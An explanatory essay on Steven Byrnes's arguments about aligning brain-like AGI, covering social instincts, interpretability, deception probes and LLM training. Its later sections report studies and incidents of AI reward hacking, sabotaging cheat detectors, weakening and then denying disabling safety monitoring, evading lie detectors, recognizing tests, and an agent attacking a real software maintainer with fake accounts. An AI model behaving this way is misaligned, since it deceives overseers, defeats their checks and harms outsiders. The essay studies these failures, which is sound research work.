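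Byrnes objects to many people's first suggestion, raising the AGI in a loving human family, by pointing out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees and that some of those people lost limbs. *Endogenous alignment* similarly argues that rewards and punishments can teach toddlers not to hit because toddlers' instincts make them teachable.

Twin studies suggest that genes matter a great deal even among humans. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, researchers can estimate the effects of genes and of a shared family from how strongly the twins' scores on some trait correlate:

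$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{genes} &= 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}}) \\
\text{shared family} &= 2\,r_{\text{fraternal}} - r_{\text{identical}}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the correlations are 0.5 and 0.3, genes account for 40 percent of the differences between people and the shared family for 10 percent. The other half comes from everything else, including friends, luck and measurement error.

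Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined 2,748 twin studies covering 17,804 traits. On average, genes accounted for 49 percent of the differences between people and shared environment for 17 percent. In 2002, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman had found similar figures for antisocial behaviour, 41 and 16 percent.

Byrnes thinks parents have less lasting influence than they hope, because grown children keep learning and settle into whatever suits their temperament. He expects the same of a brain-like AGI. He says that, as a first approximation, we should ignore its childhood and concentrate on its reward function.

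But twin studies compare people within a fairly narrow range of human upbringings. They can't show how someone would turn out without a family, and extreme deprivation does lasting harm. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, most of them from orphanages. As young adults, those who had spent more than six months in the orphanages still had more social and attention problems than other adoptees. Culture also shapes what people consider a good life, and twins who grow up in the same country mostly share a culture. Byrnes accepts that childhood could matter even more for an AGI, which might take irreversible actions or lock in its early desires before outgrowing them.

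Byrnes thinks that raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if it already had the right instincts, but that it would be slow. At 1,000 times human speed, 20 years of experience would take about a week. If training also required 5,000 hours of live conversation with one person, those conversations would take 30 weeks without a break. Several copies could talk to different people at once and then combine what they had learned. An AGI could also watch videos at high speed, with labels showing which people to admire. Byrnes believes that children learn more by watching others than many parents in rich countries assume. But videos can't provide approval reward, because nobody in them is thinking about the AGI.

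### Training a model to treat others like itself

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio ran the nearest experiment on existing AI, using language models, and described it in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They drew on research suggesting that the brain represents our own feelings and other people's in partly the same way. They gave a model pairs of prompts that were alike except that one was about the model and the other about someone else. In one pair, either "you" or "Bob" had to choose a room to steal from. They trained the model to make its internal activity more similar for the two prompts in each pair.

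The researchers tested the models by asking them to recommend a room to a burglar. One room contained something expensive and the other something cheap, and they counted sending him to the cheap one as deception.

| Model | Parameters | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7 billion | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
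| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The smallest model did as well as before on general tests, and the other two did slightly worse. The method also reduced deception in small simulated agents that had learned from reward.

These effects are large, but they may not mean the models cared more about others. The prompt gave the models a reason to mislead the burglar, so their deception didn't arise on its own. After the training, they usually told him where to find the valuables, which is honest but not obviously good. They may simply have learned to give Bob the answer they would have chosen for themselves.

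A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after such training, and it would have to tell itself apart from other people to predict what would happen next. Byrnes's objection to Millidge in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) may therefore apply here too. The overlap might fade as the AGI learned, unless something protected it. The experiment didn't test this, or whether a reward based on other people's feelings would produce a trustworthy agent.

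### Keeping sympathy and dropping spite

Byrnes thinks human social instincts are at least partly modular, so programmers could reduce spite, perhaps to zero, and make compassion stronger than in any human. An AGI could stand up to bullies without spite, out of sympathy for their victims, though it might need a little spite to recognize the feeling in people. Programmers could discourage tribalism by tuning the AGI's detectors to respond to everyone. Byrnes would leave animals out, and expects the AGI to treat them well if people want it to.

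Status-seeking would be harder to remove because, in Byrnes's model, it comes from the same approval reward as pride in following norms. Byrnes also wants to keep approval reward to counterbalance sympathy, which on its own might lead an AGI to drug people. He argues that a workable strength for sympathy must exist, since sympathy would do nothing if extremely weak and override every other motive if extremely strong. This shows that sympathy would have partial influence at some strengths, but not that the result would be good.

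*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether safety requires human-like motives. It argues that an AI's motives could be quite alien as long as the AI behaved safely whenever it had a chance to go rogue. This is a less demanding standard than building a good person. But the essay acknowledges that it doesn't fully answer the worry that an AI with long-term goals would find a harmful plan that its scruples happened to allow.

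### If the machine can suffer

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be conscious under either plan, even if its makers try to prevent this. Copying social instincts makes the ethical problem worse, because the AGI might need to feel something like pain to recognize human pain. Its makers would probably have to build many versions before one worked, and some of those might suffer. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against creating conscious AIs in a 2008 essay, *Can't Unbirth A Child*.

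Byrnes also expects many people to want rights for AGIs, especially charming ones with animated faces, whether or not the machines are conscious. This could make it harder to switch off an AGI whose instincts had gone wrong. But if AGI is going to wipe us out, he might prefer it to have something like human social instincts, because it would be more likely to carry human values into the future. He says he hasn't thought about these questions much and has no good answers.

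## Reading the learned world model of a brain-like AGI

Programmers could worry less about an AGI's drives if they could look inside it and see what it was planning. Byrnes has met a number of people who expect interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, to solve the safety problem by itself. He supports the research and would use it as part of a plan, but he strongly warns against depending on it.

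### Ten million numbered nodes

An AGI that learns from scratch forms its own concepts, and nobody labels them. In a discussion with a commenter, Byrnes pictured the world model as 10 million numbered nodes with a billion connections between them. One connection might record that node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with a strength of 0.16209. This might mean, roughly, that cars with a certain brand of tyre often have a certain style of hubcap, but nobody could tell that from the numbers. A plan would be a list of a few thousand nodes.

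The commenter suggested running the AGI's plans forward inside its own world model and rejecting any that killed 200 million people. Byrnes asked how anyone would recognize the deaths in a list of numbers. He added that a person consults their world model perhaps five times a second and edits it just as often, so nobody could inspect every plan by hand.

Researchers might be able to label the nodes, given enough time, but Byrnes doesn't count on it, for four reasons. There would be millions of nodes, some of them may be impossible to put into words, and they would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to study it would also lose to a more careless competitor. He thinks all four reasons would apply even if a brain-like world model turned out to be easier to read than an LLM.

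### What researchers have found inside LLMs

Byrnes illustrates knowledge that can't be put into words with a charismatic salesperson, who relies on thousands of habits they couldn't explain. The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more hopeful because he expects the concepts useful to an AI to be the same kind of thing as human concepts, so people could learn the unfamiliar ones. Someone from a desert tribe may have no concept of snow, but they can understand it once they see some. His view seems right for snow, but less so for a salesperson's sense of when to stop talking and let the customer decide.

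LLMs provide a partial test, because the concepts they learn are also unlabeled. A single artificial neuron usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the LLM's activity as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once, and then look at which texts activate each feature.

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers applied a version of this method, with 30 million features, to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model output "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, it output "Sacramento". But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyse.

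The labels are often less accurate than they look. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how different teams mapped the same AI and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Unreliable labels are a bigger problem than the number of nodes. Labelling 10 million nodes at one minute each would take a person about 80 working years. Other AIs could do it much faster, but they would still need a way to check whether the labels were right.

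Researchers can find something important without reading everything, though. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward model used for its training, and challenged four teams to discover this hidden objective. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it, so their success wasn't due to interpretability tools alone.

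A linear probe is a simpler tool that looks for one concept at a time. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers in their tests, at a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats. The researchers still considered this too unreliable to be a robust defence.

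Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. By the time of his July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he saw interpretability as one useful tool among many, which is close to Byrnes's view. Simple probes had also beaten more complex methods in recent interpretability experiments. These results support Byrnes's doubts about reading a whole world model, but they give more hope of finding a few chosen concepts in it.

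### A map that goes out of date

An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a map of its features remains valid until the developer trains it again. A brain-like AGI would keep learning during use. If it edited its world model five times a second, it would make 144,000 edits in an eight-hour day. Most of these edits might be trivial, and a probe for a familiar concept might keep working for months, but we can't tell from the LLM results, because they come almost entirely from frozen models.

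Byrnes has considered keeping an early snapshot of the AGI and letting it veto some of the later version's actions. He thinks this may be a good idea, but the later version might trick the snapshot. The later version might also have changed for the better, and then the snapshot would hold it back.

Pausing may put developers at less of a disadvantage than he suggests. Engineers can copy a program's state and study the copy while the original keeps running. They would lose time only if the AGI had to wait for their verdict before acting, as they would want it to before a dangerous action. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also assumes that developers won't stop for safety's sake. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and treats this as a reason to speed up interpretability research. A rule that made every company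 wait would remove the disadvantage of pausing.

### Signals that come with names

Some signals in a brain-like AGI would have labels from the start, because the programmers would write the reward function and choose what each thought assessor predicts. If the AGI had 200 assessors and ten thoughts a second, the assessors would produce 2,000 numbers a second, which a computer could easily log and check.

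Byrnes originally compared judging an AGI's thoughts to judging a chess game from a printout of the connections in Magnus Carlsen's brain. A reader objected that Carlsen's own Steering Subsystem doesn't understand chess either, and needs only the assessors' predictions about things it can recognize. The reader said people overseeing an AGI could similarly ask for predictions about things they understand. Byrnes agreed and rewrote the passage.

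He has also suggested adding 30,000 assessors just for monitoring, one for every word in a dictionary. Programmers could train them on labelled videos, and he guesses that they might add only 1 percent to the computation required. But an assessor for "dog" would show only that a plan was related to dogs. Assessors are also learned, so their predictions can be wrong, and errors are most likely when the AGI thinks of something new.

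A monitor might at least detect that this was happening. Assessors whose outputs normally match might diverge, or the valence of a plan might flip back and forth as the AGI considered different aspects of it. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about spotting such cases, but doesn't have a good answer for what should happen next. An AGI that stopped whenever it was unsure might never get anything done, and its programmers would be tempted to make it less cautious.

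Another hope is to make the world model simpler. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which almost all the connections had a strength of zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end quoted text in a program, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Each neuron in the cortex likewise has synapses with only a tiny fraction of the others. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, and a human brain has more than a million times as many.

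Byrnes has also wondered about matching the world model to Cyc, a hand-built database with hundreds of thousands of labelled concepts. Programs can learn to translate between two languages without example translations by matching how words relate to one another, so they might match the world model to Cyc the same way. He expects a fuzzy match at best, with each containing concepts the other lacks.

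### Decoding stories from brain scans

Neuroscientists already read some of the contents of brains, which have no labels either. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had three people listen to 16 hours of stories in a brain scanner. For each person, they trained a model to predict how the brain would respond to a piece of text. To decode a new story, they had a language model propose continuations and kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

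The decoder recovered the gist more than the exact words. For 72 to 82 percent of moments in a new story, its text was closer in meaning to the real words than chance would predict. The figure was 41 to 74 percent when people silently imagined telling a story. A decoder trained on one person barely worked on another. People could also defeat it by counting in sevens, naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

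Much of this would be easier with an AGI. Brain scanners measure blood flow, which changes over seconds and blurs together the activity of many thousands of neurons. Engineers could record every artificial neuron exactly and rerun the same thought with one node switched off. Copies of an AGI would also start with identical world models, so one decoder would work on all of them until they had learned different things. But the Texas team needed stories whose words they already knew, and no such recordings exist for a concept the AGI has invented. An AGI that didn't want people to read its thoughts might also learn to think about something else, as the volunteers did.

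### Reasoning that a monitor can read

LLMs have an advantage here, because they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 95 percent of the cheating when it had access to the first model's reasoning, and 60 percent when it had only its actions.

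However, a model's written reasoning can omit things that affected its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's circuit study found a similar discrepancy in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the total along one path and computed the last digit along another. When it was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation described carrying the one.

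A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models struggled to hide their aims from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without written steps. Training can make the reasoning less trustworthy. When Baker's team penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Nanda calls readable reasoning convenient but very fragile, and wants developers to avoid anything that would destroy it.

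With a brain-like AGI, developers could instead read its log of assessor outputs, and perhaps an inner monologue. One commenter on Byrnes's work argued that many intelligent people think in words, so requiring an AGI to do the same would be an easy safety measure. Another replied that people struggle to put much of their thinking into words. An inner monologue would also be a weaker safeguard than an LLM's text, because the AGI could hold its plans in its other neurons or store them in its world model, and so might never need to put the important step into words.

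### A probe for "my supervisor is deceived"

Byrnes would mainly use interpretability by building a little of it into the reward function. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines an all-powerful being offering his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporizes a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know. He attributes this to his social drives, which respond to thoughts as well as visible behaviour. A programmer might try to give an AGI something similar by using a probe to punish thoughts of deceiving people.

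Suppose an AGI runs experiments and reports to its supervisor. It gets a reward of 6 for honestly reporting a modest result and 10 for falsely reporting a great one. The programmers record the world model's activity, a list of numbers $h$, in cases where the AGI deceived her and in cases where it didn't. From these they calculate a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The probe fires when

$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

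and the AGI then loses 5 points. If the probe catches a fraction $q$ of deceptions and never fires by mistake, a false report brings an average reward of

$$10 - 5q$$

An honest report earns more than a false one if $q$, the share of false reports that the probe catches, is above 0.8. A false report earns 5.25 if $q$ is 0.95, but 7.15 if $q$ is 0.57.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports an experiment on LLMs that compared detectors with these two catch rates. Reinforcement learning with the 95 percent detector produced an honest model, while the 57 percent detector produced a deceptive one. The 57 percent detector had caught more than half the lies in its test data, but it caught hardly any of the deceptive model's lies because almost all of that model's answers scored below its threshold. Many of these answers still scored much higher than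 truthful ones, so someone who looked at the scores, and not just at whether they crossed the threshold, might have noticed the deception.

Raising the penalty doesn't reliably fix this. With a penalty of 20, honesty earns more on average if $q$ is above 0.2, but $q$ will change during training. Suppose the AGI can think about the false report in ten ways and the probe recognizes nine of them. Those nine earn −10 each and the tenth earns 10, so the AGI learns to think in the tenth way, however large the penalty. For example, it might think only about how pleased its supervisor will be, and never about what she will believe. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues more generally that trained classifiers tend to give strange outputs in unfamiliar cases, and that reinforcement learning will find and exploit them. Penalizing everything unfamiliar would also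 stop the AGI from having new ideas.

The examples used to train the probe cause another problem. If the programmers use videos of Alice deceiving Bob, the AGI may come to dislike deception by anyone. Byrnes would find that terrifying, because such an AGI might take control of people to stop them from lying. If the programmers instead use the AGI's own lies, they can label only the ones they catch, and the probe may learn to detect "my supervisor is deceived and will find out".

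Reinforcement learning can change any part of an LLM, including the activity that the probe reads. It might distort the concepts of a brain-like AGI less, because the world model would learn mostly from prediction errors. An AGI that had to predict its supervisor's behaviour, for example, would need an accurate concept of her beliefs. Reward could still teach the AGI to avoid thinking about those beliefs.

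The programmers could instead keep the probe out of training and use it only as an alarm. In a student project at Stanford, using a probe for correct answers to choose the best of 16 answers raised a language model's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, but using the same probe as the reward in training lowered accuracy by 25 points. An alarm, however, wouldn't make the AGI want to be honest. Byrnes's hope for human-like drives depends on putting something like the probe into the reward. His evidence that this can work is that many people remain honest after decades of learning.

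## Easier or harder to align than language models, 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, people who worried about AI often pictured an agent that would follow its orders literally and wreck whatever they left out, something like the boat that circled a lagoon for points. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which usually did what people meant. It gave ordinary advice when asked for help making paperclips, and many researchers began to treat the idea of a literal-minded AI as a joke. Matthew Barnett wrote that GPT-4 reliably followed basic instructions, could usually tell moral actions from immoral ones, and did what he intended rather than what he had literally asked. He took this as evidence that teaching a machine what people value was easier than the early pessimists had suggested.

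Byrnes agrees that LLMs have mostly been nice and doubts that the niceness was faked. But he still worries about brain-like AGI, because he argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the niceness came from a feature of LLM training that a brain-like AGI won't share.

### Watching people and copying them

When the next letter in a text is "a", pretraining makes an LLM more likely to output "a" in that context, so the model directly imitates what people wrote. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing like it happens in brains. Your brain predicts sounds when you listen to a friend and sends commands to your larynx when you speak, and no simple rule converts the predictions into the commands. People do copy each other, but only because they want to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you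 despise does.

Human desires and habits shape human writing, so an LLM that reproduces the writing also picks up much of people's decency. A brain-like agent without social drives would learn only facts from the same material. Byrnes says that seeing water run off a cliff doesn't make him want to jump, and such an agent would likewise watch people without wanting to do what they do.

In 2025 he estimated that 99 percent of the explanation for an LLM's skilful behaviour was that a person would have done something similar. To show what he meant, he offered some probabilities, which he said were guesses, that a model would output a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

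| Stage | Probability of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After prediction | 0.1% |
| After human feedback | 1% |
| After RLVR | 30% |

We can count how many times each stage doubles the probability:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{prediction:} \quad & \log_2 (10^{-3} / 10^{-50}) \approx 156 \\
\text{human feedback:} \quad & \log_2 (0.01 / 0.001) \approx 3.3 \\
\text{RLVR:} \quad & \log_2 (0.3 / 0.01) \approx 4.9
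\end{aligned}
$$

Prediction accounts for about 95 percent of the doublings. But a mathematician who wants a proof cares about the rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 10, which comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. The guesses therefore illustrate where an LLM gets its raw material much better than they illustrate which stage makes it useful.

### Why human feedback changes so little

Developers usually penalize an LLM for straying far from its pretrained behaviour while it learns from human feedback. Training then maximizes

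$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for an answer $y$, $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model's probabilities for different answers, and $\pi$ is the new model's. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

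Human feedback of this kind picks among things the model can already do. Suppose the pretrained model gives a helpful answer 10 percent of the time and a rude one 90 percent of the time. The helpful answer gets a reward of 1, the rude one gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The helpful answer's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, while the rude one's stays at 0.9, so the new model gives the helpful answer 45 percent of the time. An answer that started with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and got the same reward would still have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁹.

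If developers train hard against the reward model without the penalty, the LLM learns to output nonsense that happens to score well, which may be "bean bean bean". The penalty therefore keeps an LLM both capable and polite. Byrnes expects the reverse in a brain-like AGI, because reinforcement learning would have to build all its behaviour. Restricting the learning would leave the machine "writhing around", while unrestricted learning would produce a competent agent with whatever goals the reward had taught it.

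### What each stage does to decency

Byrnes sorts an LLM's behaviour into three kinds. Decent behaviour stays decent when circumstances change. Scheming behaviour looks just as nice until there is a chance to gain by betrayal. The rest is incoherent or grumpy. He drew their shares after each stage of training as pie charts without figures, so the percentages below are invented to show the pattern:

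| Stage | Decent | Scheming | Incoherent or grumpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After prediction | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| After human feedback | 90 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| After RLVR | 80 | 19 | 1 |

Training a model to predict internet text favours decent behaviour from the start, because most of the kindness in that text is sincere. Human feedback then removes most of the incoherent behaviour, but the ratio of decent to scheming behaviour stays at 12 to 1 because raters can't tell decent answers from scheming ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes expects this to favour scheming, partly on theoretical grounds and partly because heavy users reported that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more.

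He thinks RLVR makes models more competent but worsens the ratio. Developers can reduce this effect, for instance by fixing the training tasks that early models passed by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. A brain-like AGI would start without the decent share unless somebody wrote a reward function that produced one.

Nobody has measured these shares. If raters can't distinguish decent behaviour from scheming, researchers will have trouble too, so this account is only as reliable as the indirect evidence for it.

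### Could a perfect imitator be dangerous?

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a more formal reason to trust imitation. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. Training an AI to be indistinguishable from people therefore makes such a catastrophe less likely.

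Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which suppose that some part of the imitator takes over the whole. In one, from a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, so the system may contain a goal-directed part that makes them. That part's goal would be accurate predictions, and it could achieve this most reliably by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that until now the part's choices have affected only the computation it belongs to. A model of the world in which those choices end when the computation ends is simpler than one in which they affect things on Earth, and it explains the past equally well. The part would therefore have no reason to believe it could seize anything.

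In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a stranger way for a predictor to go wrong. A predictor looks for explanations of its data, and one explanation is that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting the data and plan to insert a false item at a moment when it would give them influence here. Christiano considered this possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings would have to pick our world out of some range of worlds worth influencing. A simpler explanation is that the data come directly from that range, with no beings involved.

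These replies assume that the system is biased toward simple explanations, which seems reasonable but is hard to check in a trained network. Yudkowsky also objects that a predictor is not an imitator, and often describes an LLM as an actress behind a mask. Byrnes thinks this description wrongly attributes a feature of human thinking to LLMs, because people can expect something and then decide separately what to do about it, while a pretrained LLM has no separate decision step.

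Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion only concerns extinction, and a faithful imitation of people would still include fraud and cruelty. No person has ever run as a million copies, so human history is a poor guide to what an accurate copy would do in that position. LLMs can also fail to imitate people well in unfamiliar situations, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats. Since the introduction of RLVR, developers no longer train LLMs only to imitate.

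### Cheating that spreads

By 2025 there was good evidence that LLMs trained with RLVR exploit flaws in their tests. The evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt to make a program faster, it searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring code had already computed. When METR described such cheating and asked o3 whether it was what the user intended, o3 answered no all ten times. So o3 cheated even though it could correctly state what people wanted, whereas earlier worries had been about a machine that misunderstood its instructions.

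Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious or power-hungry answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. This effect, which they named emergent misalignment, disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same, so the effect depended on the sort of author the examples implied.

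Researchers at Anthropic connected the two findings in November 2025. They taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's training. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became willing to deceive and sabotage. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to weaken the code 12 percent of the time. Chat-based safety training made it behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting helped most. It cheated as much as before, but the cheating led to much less of the other misbehavior.

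This supports Byrnes's guess about RLVR, but the cure suggests a different mechanism from the one he fears in a brain-like AGI. The reassurance left the rewards unchanged but apparently changed the kind of character that cheating implied. An LLM seems to have learned from human text that people who cheat in one way tend to misbehave in others. Imitation can therefore produce bad characters as well as good ones, and developers can use it to steer between them. They would have no comparable way to steer a brain-like AGI without social drives.

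### OpenAI's agents and the attack on a maintainer

The incidents of 2026 took place outside experiments on misalignment. In September, OpenAI published six cases under a new disclosure policy, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These incidents happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying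 explanation.

A much more closely studied case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It described the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

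*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack. The researchers took the model's summary of its own work just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on while another program faked the results of its actions.

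With about four additions, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of bounds more often than not. With all 16, it still attacked in every run, but it attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the summary also contained a section headed DO NOT ATTACK. Six of the seven models compared attacked frequently, even though they answered, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm.

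When Mythos 5 did justify itself, its reasoning was often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid inferences that the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Byrnes's sociopaths likewise know what is right without caring about it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may simply have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, much as Anthropic had found with its cheating model. But the excuses fit Byrnes's picture less well. People often make such excuses to themselves, but an agent that gave people no weight would have no need to persuade itself that they weren't real, unless it had learned that someone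 was reading its reasoning.

It is hard to say how common this is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which found four cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems and nothing else as serious. The search didn't cover AISI's tests. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The search began by looking for signs of an internet connection, so it shows that such break-ins were rare, but not how a model would behave if it had the chance more often.

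### Is reinforcement learning closing the gap?

If the decency comes from prediction and the trouble from RLVR, then LLMs should become more like the feared agent as developers use more reinforcement learning. The cheating and the incidents support this, but users' everyday experience is evidence against it. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* sought Byrnes out in 2026 because the latest version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. They discussed RLVR as a "thin layer" of consequentialism on top of imitation.

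Byrnes doesn't expect the layer to stay thin. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that either LLMs will keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence instead, or somebody will modify LLMs to reach it through planning and reinforcement, which will also make them ruthless.

One reader objected that an LLM could become a powerful planner and still keep human-like goals, because training would build the planner on top of an imitated person. In reply, Byrnes imagined millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asked how they could invent whole new sciences, as people have since the Stone Age. They would need some way to choose which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. Choosing ideas by their success at some objective would make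 the influence of the original human text fade with every century, until the objective determined everything.

Another reader thought it more than 50 percent likely that repeating character training as the system learned would keep it nice. People set themselves goals that fit their existing values, get better at achieving them, and often notice when the results go against those values. Byrnes would reply that people have innate drives that keep correcting them, while an LLM has only what it has learned so far. They disagree about whether a learned character can supervise its own further learning, and no experiment has run long enough to settle the question.

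### When the supervisor has to learn too

AI companies hope to use trusted AIs to check the work of stronger ones. Byrnes sees little use for this with brain-like AGI. Developers would first need a trustworthy AGI to act as the supervisor, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak one trustworthy. Even if they had one, its goals could shift as it supervised, because judging a stronger AGI whose ideas kept changing would require learning those ideas itself.

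Spot checks would fail as well. Suppose an AGI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A supervisor that looks at one decision in a thousand can't tell whether that decision is sensible without knowing what the AGI has learned, and it would have to redo most of the work to find out.

With LLMs, the supervisor can at least stay fixed while it checks. In tests by UK AISI, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and both refused to help with such research much less often than earlier models. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6. The institute also couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized they were being tested.

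Any test before release is less reliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues dropped GPT-6 Astra from their replays of the incident because it realized too often that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Claude models, but it also remarked more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment. Developers can release exactly the LLM they tested, but they can't be sure that it behaves the same when it thinks nobody is testing it. A brain-like AGI would have this problem and would also keep changing after the test.

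### Reasons to expect an easier job

Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about whether anyone can solve the alignment problem. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, by selecting genes for innate drives, which then shaped what each person came to want. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky expects AI developers to be in the same position. Programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the drives themselves, in code they could read and discuss. An LLM has no such code for its character, which emerges from training on billions of pages by many authors before developers adjust it slightly.

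Humans are also a working example that neuroscientists can study. The article in Asterisk predicts that some of the most relevant insights for AI alignment will come from studying how the brain's steering system teaches its learner. A machine that learned the way the cortex does, from sights and sounds as well as text, might also form concepts closer to ours than an LLM does. That would make it easier to aim a reward at the right concept, though the machine's speed and lack of a human life could make its concepts less like ours.

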